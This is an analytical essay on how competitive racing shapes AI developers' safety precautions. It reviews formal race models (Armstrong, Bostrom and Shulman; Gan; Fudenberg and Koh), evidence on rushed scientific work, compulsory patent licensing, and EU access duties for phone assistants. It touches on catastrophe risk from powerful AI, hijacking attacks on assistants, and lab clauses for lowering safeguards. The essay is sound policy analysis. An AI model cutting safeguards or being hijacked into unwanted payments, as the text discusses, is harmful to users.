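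Firms racing to be first do not always work at full speed. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that a tiny head start can make a rival give up, provided the rival has no chance of overtaking. Economists call this pre-emption. The leader then has no reason to hurry and can work at the cheapest speed.

In another version of their model, a firm can overtake its rival because each sees the other's progress only after a delay. In each period, a firm can stop, advance one step, or advance two steps at more than twice the cost of one. Firms that are level advance two steps at a time, at least near the end. A firm two or more steps behind drops out. A bigger prize makes level firms race for longer, but it has no effect if one firm is already two steps ahead.

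Suppose the patent is worth 100, and each period costs a firm 5 if it goes slowly and 12 if it goes fast. Two tied firms will then both go fast when they have eight or fewer steps left. If a rule halves the prize to 50, they will both go fast only when they have four or fewer left. With more steps left, each chooses at random between stopping, going slowly and going fast. A simultaneity duty could slow a close race by making first place worth less.

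In this model, working faster costs more money but doesn't change the quality of the finished invention. The result applies to safety only if developers gain speed by skipping tests. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found that two firms both work harder when the one behind catches up. This result is also about effort. Data are needed to determine whether people do worse work when finishing first is worth more.

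### Rushed work in structural biology

Some of the best data come from structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, started from a model much like the release-date model above. A scientist decides how long to work on an idea. More time improves the quality, but another team may publish first. The first team to publish receives a larger share of the project's value than the second. Scientists in this model spend less time on a project if the two shares differ more or if a competitor is more likely to be working on it. If the shares were equal, they would have no reason to rush.

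To test this, they used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where journals require researchers to deposit their results. Their main sample has 20,434 protein shapes, each the first of its kind in the archive. Researchers find a shape by growing a crystal of the protein, firing X-rays at it and fitting a model to the resulting pattern. Growing a better crystal and fitting the model more carefully both take time.

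The archive makes it possible to judge the quality of the work separately from its importance. Hill and Stein combined three measures: how much detail the X-ray data contain, how well the proposed shape fits data that the researcher set aside, and how many of the shape's angles are implausible. The archive calculates or checks all three, so researchers cannot exaggerate them.

Hill and Stein then estimated how much attention each protein was likely to attract, using only facts known beforehand, such as its species and the number of earlier papers about it. They compared a protein at the 90th percentile of this ranking with one at the 10th. Teams were over 60% more likely to race each other on the higher-ranked protein. Researchers finished it about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of their work was 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality scores are normally distributed, a drop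 of that size would move an average piece of work down to about the 24th percentile.

Important proteins might be harder, but that seems to explain only a small part of the quality difference. When Hill and Stein adjusted for protein size, which strongly predicts quality, the difference shrank by only about 10%. It also remained when they compared projects by the same lead researcher, so it does not come only from careless researchers choosing important proteins.

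Hill and Stein's most useful comparison is with structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job is to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups have less to gain from being first, and they publish papers on only 19% of their results, compared with 83% for other researchers. The quality of their work also fell as the proteins became more important, but much less than other researchers' did. If important proteins were harder in some hidden way, it should have fallen just as much. Hill and Stein attribute the difference to competition and consider the resulting estimate of lost quality conservative.

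They also ran a survey experiment with 309 structural biologists. Some read that another team was almost certainly working on a similar project, and others read that almost certainly no other team was. Each then estimated how long they would take to submit a paper and said which checks they would do first.

| Comparison | Difference in time | Difference in quality |
|---|---|---|
| Important and unimportant proteins | About 2.5 months less | 0.7 standard deviations lower |
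| The same, after subtracting the pattern in structural-genomics groups | Over 4 months less | 0.4 standard deviations lower |
| Human and other proteins (human ones are 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race) | About 2 months less | 0.2 standard deviations lower |
| Survey: a rival is likely or unlikely | 11 months instead of 17 | 3.4% lower score for planned checks |

In the survey, the expected time fell by a third, but the score for planned checks barely changed. Scientists under pressure may work longer hours, put other projects aside or do each check less thoroughly. They may also be unwilling to admit they would skip a check. A shorter testing window at an AI company could likewise mean less testing or the same testing in less time. The fall in measured quality suggests scientists do not fully make up for the lost time.

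The results probably apply beyond proteins. Hill and Stein asked scientists in other fields, from ecology to optics, the same questions and received more than 8,000 complete answers. In every field, competition reduced the time scientists expected to take, and in nearly all fields it reduced the checks they planned. A review in Jotwell, an online law journal, links the study to patents, where some scholars fear that rewarding the first to file gives inventors less reason to refine their inventions.

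Winning these races brings a smaller reward than scientists' accounts suggest. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023), an earlier study of the same archive, found that winners get more attention but not all of it, and that teams that lost a race were only 2.6% less likely to publish. If a partial reward is enough to make people rush, much of the rush may remain under a simultaneity duty that leaves the first company some advantage.

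The main study supports the idea that companies test less when being first is worth more, but it compared more and less important projects under the same division of credit between first and second, and did not observe a change in the rules. A simultaneity duty would make that division more equal, which should reduce rushing. It would also give more companies the function, and in Hill and Stein's model scientists rush more when a competitor is more likely. These effects oppose each other unless the duty completely removes the advantage of being first, in which case extra competitors would make no difference.

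The structural-genomics groups come closest to researchers working without a reward for being first. On average they deposited their results more than a year sooner than other researchers, mainly because they often did not write a paper. They spent slightly more time on important proteins than on less important ones, while other researchers spent less time on the important ones. Removing the reward for being first may therefore change which products get the most testing without making every release later.

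Hill and Stein compared each first version with the best one in the archive and found that later work by other scientists closed about three-quarters of the quality gap. Improving a protein structure usually requires a new crystal and a new experiment, which costs about $120,000 each time. Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971 on improving structures that others had rushed.

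Software is easier to repair. OpenAI, for example, fixed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day. This weakens the case for a long testing window when a fault merely annoys people. But an update cannot undo a password theft or an unwanted bank transfer, so for such faults the weeks before release matter more than they do for a biologist.

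## How the gap between rivals changes the care they take

The release-date model treated the rival's plans as fixed and counted only the harm that the developer itself bears. In a race model, each developer chooses how careful to be in response to the others, and a disaster at one can hurt them all. Most of these models describe companies or states competing to build a very powerful technology, and the key variable is the capability gap between them.

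### The gap divided by enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a simple model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

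A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The enmity *e* is how much worse the team considers a rival's success than its own. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who succeeds, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the team behind has two options:

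- It can accept defeat. The leader's AI works with probability *s*, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to the team behind.
- It can overtake. For a higher score it needs a safety level just below *s* − Δ, so its own AI works with about that probability, which is worth *s* − Δ.

Overtaking pays if *s* − Δ is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, which is the same as *s* being greater than Δ/*e*. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without making it worthwhile for the other team to overtake, so it chooses

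*s* = Δ/*e*, or 1 if the gap is larger than the enmity.

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. The table applies it to a leader with a gap of 0.4.

| Case | Gap | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Sharing narrows the gap | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| Sharing narrows the gap and reduces enmity | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 60% |
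| Sharing only reduces enmity | 0.4 | 0.25 | 1 | 0% |

Sharing therefore makes the leader less careful if it reduces the gap by a larger percentage than it reduces enmity, and more careful if it reduces enmity by the larger percentage.

A team that may use the winner's technology has less to lose by coming second. Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies or discoveries among the ways to reduce enmity, along with building trust, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. All of these are voluntary. A legal order to share might not make two companies trust each other more, but it could still reduce what each loses by coming second, which is enough to lower enmity in the formula.

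If rivals share everything just before the finish, the gap between them is zero. The leader's safety is then also zero, unless enmity is zero, because the higher score always wins and even the smallest cut in safety breaks a tie.

### What the teams know about each other

The formula holds only if the teams know each other's capabilities. If no team knows any capability, even its own, each of *n* teams expects to win with probability 1/*n*. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*. The same cut lowers the team's expected payoff by ε/*n*, because its own AI is more likely to fail if it wins. The gain and loss are equal at *s* = μ/(*en*), again capped at 1.

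If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), capped at 1, so strong teams are more careful than weak ones. The next table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas, when capabilities range from 0 to 1.5.

| Race | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Teams know all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
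| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

In every case compared, the race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. Whether it is safer for them to know every team's capability or only their own depends on the enmity between them. Adding teams makes the race more dangerous at all three levels of knowledge, except when capability counts for much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom beats many others. The effect of adding teams matters for technology sharing because sharing can bring in developers that could not otherwise compete.

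### When luck decides part of the race

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of these assumptions but allowed the team with the lower score to win by luck. Their model has two states competing over a dangerous military technology. A number *m*, called decisiveness, determines how much a higher score helps. With a score 0.1 higher than its rival's, a state wins 62% of the time if *m* is 5 and 88% of the time if *m* is 20. In the limit of infinite *m*, the state with the higher score always wins and the leader's safety is again Δ/*e*.

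Luck makes a narrow gap much less dangerous. For two tied states, the model's equations give a safety level of 2/(*me*), up to 1. When enmity (*e*) is 1, tied states choose a safety level of 1, meaning every precaution, if *m* is 2 or less, 0.5 if *m* is 4, and 0.2 if *m* is 10. Cutting safety is tempting only if a small advantage is likely to decide the race. A race to put a new function on phones is probably less decisive than a race for a weapon, because users can switch to another assistant later.

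Decisiveness also determines whether it is dangerous for rivals to know each other's progress. States compete less when they discover they are far apart, but cut safety to win when they discover they are close. In one set of simulations with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge was the riskier case only when decisiveness (*m*) was above about 6.

Two Cold War cases illustrate the two effects. In 1957 the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Public knowledge of each side's capabilities might have prevented this race. In the second case, such knowledge intensified a race. The launch of the satellite Sputnik showed Washington that a close rival had reached orbit first, and the United States sped up a delayed programme. Emery-Xu and colleagues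 chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases do not test it.

The model can also include danger caused by the loser, for example through risky tests of its own. Each state then chooses half the safety it would choose if only the winner's safety mattered, when neither knows its own or its rival's capability, enmity is 1, and both contribute equally to overall safety. This is because each bears the full burden of its precautions but gets only half the benefit. Companies whose assistants can all act on the same phone may be similarly tempted to leave precautions to others.

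### The leader's room to pause

Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2013 race model, later applied its logic to openness in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). The paper defines openness as releasing all relevant source code and publishing ideas as soon as practicable. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mostly in computing power and data, so more of them get close to the frontier.

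A leader with a small lead may be unable to stop for safety work. In Bostrom's example, designing and testing a way to control an AI takes six months and can start only after the rest of the system works. A leader that is nine months ahead can do this work and still finish first. If sharing cuts its lead to two months, a less careful rival will pass it before the work is half done. The leader may also have to give up safeguards that make its AI slower or less capable. Bostrom expects that if many competitors are near the frontier, at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

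This argument depends on the leader being far enough ahead to pause. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models are about three months behind, which suggests that few developers could pause for six months today, with or without a duty to share. Sharing could still make shorter pauses impossible. If it cut a developer's lead from 13 weeks to four, the developer could no longer spend six weeks on testing and stay ahead.

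A general rule could also change the speed of progress, though Bostrom considers the overall effect unclear. If developers earn less from their ideas, they may spend less on research, which would slow progress and leave more time for safety work. But publishing ideas saves other developers from repeating the same work, which would speed progress up.

Different kinds of openness affect a race differently. Bostrom favours sharing safety methods and letting outsiders examine a developer's plans. Openness in general makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits of AI to itself. But it can also lead many developers to use the same code, so their systems may all have the same flaw.

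### When the developer behind takes the risks

A narrower gap can also make a race safer. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model two states that learn about a risky technology over time. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and moves up by chance. In every period it can wait or deploy a version of the technology no more advanced than its own level. Below level 3, a version at the state's own level is more likely to cause a disaster than one a level lower. At level 3 the state has mastered the technology and cannot cause a disaster. Each state's payoff is −1 if there is a disaster, −*e* if it loses and 0 if it wins, where *e* is again enmity and is less than 1.

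If both states are at level 2 and both wait, each has an even chance of losing, so its expected loss is *e*/2. If one instead deploys the level 1 version now, it ends the race with probability *p*, including a small probability δ of a disaster. Deploying is better if *pe*/2 is greater than δ. With *p* at 20% and δ at 1%, a state deploys if enmity *e* is above 0.1.

A state that is still at level 1 can deploy the same version only at the limit of its knowledge, where the risk of disaster might be 11%. Whether it gambles depends on enmity and on how likely the weak version is to win:

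| Enmity multiplied by *p* | What the state behind does | What happens to the overall risk if it catches up |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Waits | It stays at zero |
| Medium | Waits | It rises, because both states now deploy |
| High | Gambles | It falls, because the state can deploy the same version more safely |

This pattern holds only if a cautious deployment carries a small risk and a gamble carries a moderate one. The medium case agrees with the 2013 race model, in which a close race is dangerous. The high case does not, because a state that is behind can still win by taking a risk. In the 2013 model with known capabilities, the leader always wins, so the losing team's carelessness never matters.

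Sharing technology could make a desperate competitor more careful, or it could bring a new one into the race. Stafford and colleagues argue that two bitter rivals take less risk when they are at the same level than when one is behind, but that openness also gives dangerous abilities to states that had no chance before. They suspect that additional competitors increase the risk too, because each has less hope of winning with a safe version.

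Their model also gives a reason to be cautious about sharing partial safety improvements. When a powerful version becomes somewhat safer, states that had avoided it may start to use it, which can raise the overall risk, although a large enough improvement lowers it. The same problem could arise if a platform owner gave competitors a safeguard that stopped only some hijacking attacks, and they responded by letting their assistants make payments without asking the user.

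An experiment with human players supports the idea that being behind makes people take risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants repeatedly chose between safe development and faster, unsafe development. Those who fell behind chose the unsafe option more often. The players were individuals in a game, and each bore the risk of their own choices, so the result may not carry over to companies with boards, lawyers and a reputation to protect.

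A leader could also share technology in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the lagging state agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. Such a pact can last without outside enforcement, but if leadership is very valuable, it works only when the gap is neither too wide nor too narrow. A simultaneity duty contains no such exchange. Google may require certification for some functions, but competing developers do not have to give up any research to be certified.

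### Escaping a close rival

Economists have found a similar pattern in how competition affects innovation. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, argued that a firm level with its rival innovates to get ahead, while a firm far behind may lose interest in innovating as competition gets tougher.

Suppose a firm that is ahead earns 10, two level firms earn 4 each, and a firm that is behind earns nothing. A level firm gains 6 by getting ahead, and a firm that is behind gains 4 by catching up. If tougher competition cuts level firms' profit from 4 to 1 each, getting ahead is worth 9 and catching up is worth only 1. In data on British firms from 1973 to 1994, innovation first rose and then fell as competition increased.

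If a regulator required a one-time transfer of technology, it would bring rival firms level and give each more reason to get ahead. A duty to share every later innovation would also reduce the reward for getting ahead. If it reduced the leader's profit to that of a firm level with its rival, a level firm would gain nothing from innovating. In practice, the innovating firm would keep some advantage from better service or a better assistant, so part of the incentive would remain. The study used patents to measure innovation, and patents do not show how carefully the firms tested their products.

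### Sharing once and sharing continuously

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the limiting case of continuous sharing, with three AI laboratories in a takeoff period. The period starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to use for making models more capable. Using more brings the laboratory to the end of the period sooner, which improves its chance of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time for safety research. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all three.

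A laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the delay removes enough danger. Gan measures this by cumulative hazard, which is the danger added up over the whole period. In the main example, a month has to reduce it by at least 8.25 percentage points, for three reasons:

| Reason to go faster | Contribution to the required reduction |
|---|---|
| The laboratory gets its reward sooner | 0.25 points |
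| It counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds | 0.50 points |
| It improves its chance of winning the prize | 7.50 points |

If every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately, all three work from the same frontier, so none can get ahead and speed no longer helps win the prize. Each laboratory's research also moves all three forward, so each one weighs the whole added danger against the time saved. Only the 0.25 points remain, which is also what a common rule for the three laboratories would require. The takeoff period lasts 69 months instead of 18, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 6%. If Gan instead assumes a 25% probability of catastrophe under racing, sharing lowers it to about 4%.

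These numbers illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. The laboratories that share put only 0.06% of their computing power into capability research, partly because the model leaves out the money they would earn from better products along the way. The model also holds their safety effort constant. The direction of the result is more informative than its size, because it contradicts the 2013 model, in which total sharing just before the finish leads to no precautions.

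The two models give different results because sharing stops at different points. In the 2013 race, the teams start level but then work separately, so each can still get ahead by cutting safety. With continuous publication, competitors immediately receive every gain from cutting corners, so a laboratory that cuts safety takes on the danger without getting ahead.

A duty to share model weights on the day of release would fall between these cases, because developers could keep their progress private until then and still race to release first. Gan notes that delaying publication or keeping research private brings back part of the contest, and that published findings would also reach foreign rivals. If the prize depended half as much on arriving early, the takeoff period would last about 29 months and the probability of catastrophe would be 49%.

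Sharing has the opposite effect if it only lets another competitor in. When four laboratories keep their findings private, each puts 95% of its computing power into capability research instead of 50%. The period shrinks to about 15 months, and the probability of catastrophe rises to 81%.

### Restraint when progress is hidden

Competitors may also hold back without any sharing, provided each can see whether the other is holding back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop. A safety threshold, such as the state of research on controlling AI, rises at a fixed rate slower than the firms' top speed. While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

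If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, both can stay at the threshold, and racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium, because at least one firm would gain by changing its plan alone. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can last. In the careful outcome, a leader at the threshold slows down to let the other firm catch up, and then both advance only as fast as safety does. The leader slows down only if it expects the other firm to do the same. In one example, a leader facing a firm that always races earns 0.3448 by racing too, and 0.3396 by first slowing down until the other firm draws level.

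Fudenberg and Koh then assume that a firm deploys new capabilities after a fixed lag and that they stay hidden until then. A longer lag makes racing in secret more attractive, because the firm builds a larger lead before the other can respond. In the same example, with a constant risk of disaster above the threshold, holding back is worth 0.40 to each firm. Racing in secret is worth 0.34 if the other firm notices at once, and its value approaches 0.42 as the lag grows. Racing becomes the better choice once the lag exceeds about 0.6 units of time, long enough for a firm at full speed to get 0.3 past the threshold.

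Private testing creates a lag of this kind, so the weeks spent making a product safer can also make it harder for competitors to trust each other. The early notice in the draft measures for Apple would reduce this problem without shortening any test. It could also make a close race worse, as public knowledge does in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues. In that model, states choose their level of safety once, so they can use information only to judge whether cutting safety is likely to benefit them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms respond to each other repeatedly. A firm that sees its rival speed up can do the same, and this threat discourages both from speeding up in the first place. Early notice is more likely to help where the same companies compete over many releases, as Apple and its competitors do.

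### From the models to a phone

Sharing access changes different terms in these models than sharing technology does. When Google opens screen automation to competing assistants, a developer that comes second loses less because it can still reach Android users, but the gap between the companies' AI models does not immediately change. In the 2013 model, this reduces enmity while the gap stays the same, so the leader becomes more careful.

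Opening access to phones probably has little effect on the race to build better models. If that access makes up a tenth of what a developer would lose by coming second, opening it fully reduces enmity from 1 to 0.9. With a gap of 0.1 between rivals, safety then rises only from 0.10 to 0.11. In Gan's example, reducing the prize from half of what is at stake to a quarter lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 49%, but access to a phone's functions is unlikely to change the prize that much.

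Over several years, access could also change the gap, because a competitor could put extra earnings into research and, where users and privacy law allow it, train better models on data from its assistant. This would narrow the gap if the competitor is behind, but widen it if the competitor is already ahead, as Anthropic was with computer-using assistants. Apple's Siri AI reportedly runs on Google's technology, so opening the iPhone may have little effect on the order in which companies build the best models. The Commission's decision on Google's search data is closer to technology sharing, but the gap it could narrow is in search quality.

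Most race models also assume a disaster that hurts every competitor, whereas a hijacked assistant mainly harms its users and the company that made it. Stafford and colleagues tested a version of their model in which a disaster hurts only the state that deployed the technology, and their main results still held. Rivalry alone can therefore make competitors careless, even if each is harmed only by its own accidents. But in that case, a company no longer has to hurry to stop a careless rival from causing a shared disaster.

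### When a rival releases first

Some AI companies' safety frameworks, which describe the safeguards a model needs before release, include rules about what the company may do if a rival is less careful. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 let the company adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

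The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer created a serious risk for the world by passing, or being about to pass, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little to the danger.

Such clauses tie one company's precautions to those of the least careful developer near the frontier. Access sharing is unlikely to trigger them, because an assistant that gains the ability to tap buttons on a phone still runs on the same model. Sharing weights could trigger them. If a law gave five developers the weights of a dangerous model and one released it without safeguards, the other four would be in the situation these clauses describe. A developer ahead of everyone else cannot use them, because no rival has yet released anything comparable.

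## What forced sharing has done for innovation and competition

The race models predict how careful developers would be if sharing narrowed the gap between them. They cannot show whether forced sharing leads to more inventions or more competition, as its supporters expect and its critics deny. Economists have measured what happened when governments forced companies in other industries to share. Most of this research is about orders to license patents, a form of technology sharing. Evidence on access sharing comes from telephone networks and the first years of the DMA.

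### Companies that received the patents

During the First World War, the United States confiscated German and other enemy-owned patents. From 1919 to 1926, the Chemical Foundation, acting for the US government, licensed 727 of the chemical patents to 326 American firms. Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, used these licences to test whether such licensing discourages or encourages invention. A firm that can copy a German dye has less reason to develop its own, but making the dye also teaches it chemistry that may help it invent something new.

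Moser and Voena compared 336 narrow fields of chemistry in which American firms received at least one licence with about 6,900 related fields in which they received none. After the war, American inventors obtained 0.151 more patents a year in a licensed field than in other fields. That is nearly 25% of the average of 0.619, though their headline estimate is 20%. French inventors, who could not use the licences, showed no such increase.

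The American firms chose which patents to license, and they seem to have picked fields in which Americans were weak rather than fields that were about to grow anyway. When Moser and Voena allowed for this choice in two ways, one estimate was slightly smaller and the other somewhat larger.

The full effect took eight or nine years to appear, because a patent leaves out much of what a manufacturer needs to know. In 1923 a trained American chemist could not make a gout drug from the confiscated German patent. The German company BASF had left critical details of its Haber-Bosch process out of its patent application, and American firms needed almost a decade to reproduce it. Sharing model weights helps a competitor much sooner. With suitable computers, it can run the model within days, although it would not learn from the weights alone how to train a better one.

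The 1956 settlement with AT&T tested the same idea in peacetime. It required AT&T's group of companies, the Bell System, to license 7,820 patents for free, or 1.3% of all US patents then in force. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) counted how often other companies' later patents cited the Bell patents, and compared this with citations to similar patents from other owners. In the published version (2020), they matched the two groups of patents exactly.

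In the first five years, citations by other companies rose by 17%, or about 1,000. Start-ups and individual inventors accounted for more than two-thirds of the increase. Their citations rose by 32%, while those of large, old companies rose by only about 6%. Large companies are better at negotiating licences, so they probably had less to gain from an order.

The size of the effect varies between technologies. Watzinger and colleagues cite one study in which later innovation rose by 50% after courts cancelled patents, and another in which gene patents made no difference to later research. Courts tend to hear disputes about important patents, which may explain the first result. A forced licence can help other inventors a great deal if the patent was what held them back.

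### Companies that had to license them

Critics of forced sharing worry more that the owner may stop inventing if others can use the results. *The Economic Effects of Compulsory Patent Licensing* (F. M. Scherer, 1977) compared US companies under antitrust licensing orders with companies of similar size in the same industries. The companies under orders did not spend less on research, and if anything spent more. However, courts tend to order licences from companies with many valuable patents, and such companies usually do a lot of research, so they might have spent even more without the orders.

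*Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?* (Baten, Bianchi and Moser, 2015) followed the German owners of the confiscated patents. Its data cover 79,591 chemical patents that Germany issued for applications between 1900 and 1930. In 101 of 212 research fields, American firms had licensed at least one German invention. After 1918, German inventors applied for 2.97 more patents a year in those fields than in the others, an increase of 28% compared with their earlier average of 10.77.

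Some of the new patents may have been of little value, filed mainly to obstruct competitors. Baten and colleagues therefore looked separately at patents that the owner had paid to renew for at least five years, which was expensive in Germany. These increased by 17%. The increase was largest in fields with little previous competition, which suggests that the German firms invented more because they faced new rivals.

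Two other influences make the exact size of the effect uncertain. Patenting may already have been growing slightly faster in the licensed fields before 1918, which would exaggerate the effect. But many of these fields, such as dyes and explosives, had too many factories after the war, which would have discouraged new inventions.

The German firms lost patents in the United States but kept those they held in Germany, so they could still earn money from their inventions at home. They also had reason to see the confiscation as a result of the war rather than a rule that would apply to all their future work.

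Bell built less on its own patents after the settlement, though the decline was smaller than the increase among other companies. Watzinger and colleagues think Bell's reaction was mild because it was a regulated monopoly. Regulators let it charge prices that covered its costs and a set return on its investment. The settlement also barred Bell from every industry except telecommunications, so it lost no sales to newcomers elsewhere. Bell's mild reaction is poor evidence of how Apple and Google would respond, because they have no guaranteed return and compete directly with the assistants they must allow on their platforms.

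### Technology without access, and access without technology

The US government had sued Bell to create competition in telephone equipment, but follow-on innovation increased only in other industries, where Bell did not compete. About 42% of the free patents were for telecommunications, so a lack of patents cannot explain why innovation did not increase there.

A manufacturer could now build a telephone with Bell's technology but had almost nobody to sell it to. Bell's operating companies owned or controlled 85% of local telephone facilities and 98% of long-distance ones. They bought all their equipment from Western Electric, Bell's own manufacturer, and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else.

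The settlement shortened one part of the exclusive period in the earlier formula, competitors' wait for the technology, but let Bell make them wait for access as long as it wanted. On Android, by contrast, competitors already have capable assistants, and the Commission's decision removes the barrier to access. If the Bell result applies to Android, opening Android to them should do more for competition between assistants than ordering Google to license its AI patents.

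Later telecoms regulation is a closer match to the DMA, because it made telephone companies let competitors use their networks. In *Regulation and Investment in Network Industries* (2012), Michał Grajek and Lars-Hendrik Röller examined more than 70 fixed-line companies in 20 European countries over ten years. Stronger access rules were associated with less investment, both by individual companies and by the industry as a whole. They also found that regulators tended to extend access where the established companies had invested more. A company that expects this has less reason to build a better network.

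Service can improve even when investment falls. In *Unbundling the Incumbent* (2015), Nardotto, Valletti and Verboven studied British broadband after the regulator had made BT open its local lines. They found that competitors' entry brought more households online only in the early years, but continued to improve service quality after that. This is compatible with lower investment, since competitors can offer faster connections over existing lines while everybody spends less on new ones. Comparisons between countries are harder to interpret than comparisons within one, because countries with stricter access rules may also have networks that differ in other ways.

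Adding a function to a phone's operating system costs far less than digging up a street to lay telephone lines, so a gatekeeper needs less profit to justify it. But telephone companies could charge competitors for access, while the DMA requires gatekeepers to provide it for free, which makes that profit harder to earn.

The telecoms research also shows that access can give competitors less reason to build something of their own. *Assessing and Improving the DMA's Impact* (Feasey, Monti and de Streel, 2026) describes a similar conflict within the DMA: opening a platform makes it more attractive to users, which may deter companies from launching a rival. An AI company with full access to Android, for example, might give up plans for its own phone.

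### Existing inventions and future ones

The wartime licences and Bell's free licences covered inventions that already existed. A simultaneity duty also covers functions that nobody has invented yet, so it has a much larger effect on the incentive to invest.

Suppose a project costs €60 million. It earns €100 million if the company can keep the invention to itself, but only €40 million if it has to share. An order to share existing inventions costs the company €60 million in earnings on a project it has already paid for. The company still starts its next project, because it expects a profit of €40 million. Under a standing duty to share new inventions as well, it would expect to lose €20 million on that project and would not start it.

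A one-time order can have the same effect if the company expects another one. If the chance of having to share the next invention is *q*, the project is expected to earn 100 − 60*q* million euros and is worth starting only if *q* is below two-thirds. The German chemical firms could reasonably assume *q* was close to zero after the war. In the EU, Google has to assume *q* is close to one for a new function that counts as an addition to one of the 11 Android features.

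In practice, a simultaneity duty reduces earnings by less than this example assumes. If sharing access cut earnings only from €100 million to €80 million, the project would still go ahead.

The standing duty covers future functions, which is why competitors need it and gatekeepers dislike it. If Google had to share only the functions it had in July 2026, it could open all of those and reserve every later one for Gemini. AI functions change so quickly that the opened ones might be out of date within a year or two. A competitor that can count on access to future functions has a better reason to invest in an assistant for Android. The licensing studies did not test this trade-off between the gatekeeper's incentive and its competitors'. The nearest precedent is access to telephone networks, which regulators maintained for years.

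### The risk that one assistant takes over

In *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), a paper about the draft measures for Android, the economist Fiona Scott Morton argues that regulators should open phones now because they may not get a second chance. She warns that the market for AI assistants could tip, which means that one company gets so far ahead that it takes nearly all the users.

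Most people carry only one phone, the argument goes, so an assistant has to work well on that phone to reach them. If only Gemini can see the screen and operate other apps on Android, more people will use Gemini. Google can learn from their requests and improve its models, which attracts more users. Competitors get fewer requests to learn from and fall further behind.

Internet search developed in this way, according to Scott Morton. Google paid Apple about 36% of search revenue to be the default search engine on Apple's devices, and manufacturers of Android phones had to preinstall Google Search. In 2024 a US court found that these agreements had illegally maintained Google's monopoly, because competitors never received enough searches to improve their products. By then, European and American authorities had tried for more than a decade to restore competition, mostly without success. A rule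 that takes effect before the market tips could prevent a repeat.

Scott Morton is also concerned about the iPhone. Apple reportedly pays Google about $1 billion a year to base its AI on Gemini. If Apple allowed no other assistants, Google's technology would have a privileged place on almost every phone in Europe. The Android decision does not cover this partnership, so Scott Morton wants the Commission to investigate it separately.

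The strength of this argument depends mainly on whether people with one phone also use only one assistant. They can open a second assistant as an ordinary app or use it on a computer at work. Scott Morton replies that an ordinary app cannot do the most useful tasks and is unlikely to succeed. This is plausible for an assistant that books tickets or answers messages, but less so for one that people mostly use to ask questions.

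The comparison with search also depends on users being as valuable for improving an assistant as searches were for improving a search engine. AI developers have other ways to improve their models, including distillation, and their leads have lasted months. Scott Morton acknowledges that AI services arguably face stronger competition today than Google Search did when it signed its first exclusive contracts. But the market could change faster than search did, so the present number of competitors doesn't guarantee future competition.

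If the market can tip, every developer has a much stronger reason to hurry. Launching a month earlier could decide who has the users for the next ten years, so a developer that spent an extra month on testing would risk losing far more than a month of sales. An access duty would reduce this pressure for Google and Apple, because they could no longer use their phones to lock out competitors. The AI companies would still have to race each other for users, and more of them would have a realistic chance of winning.

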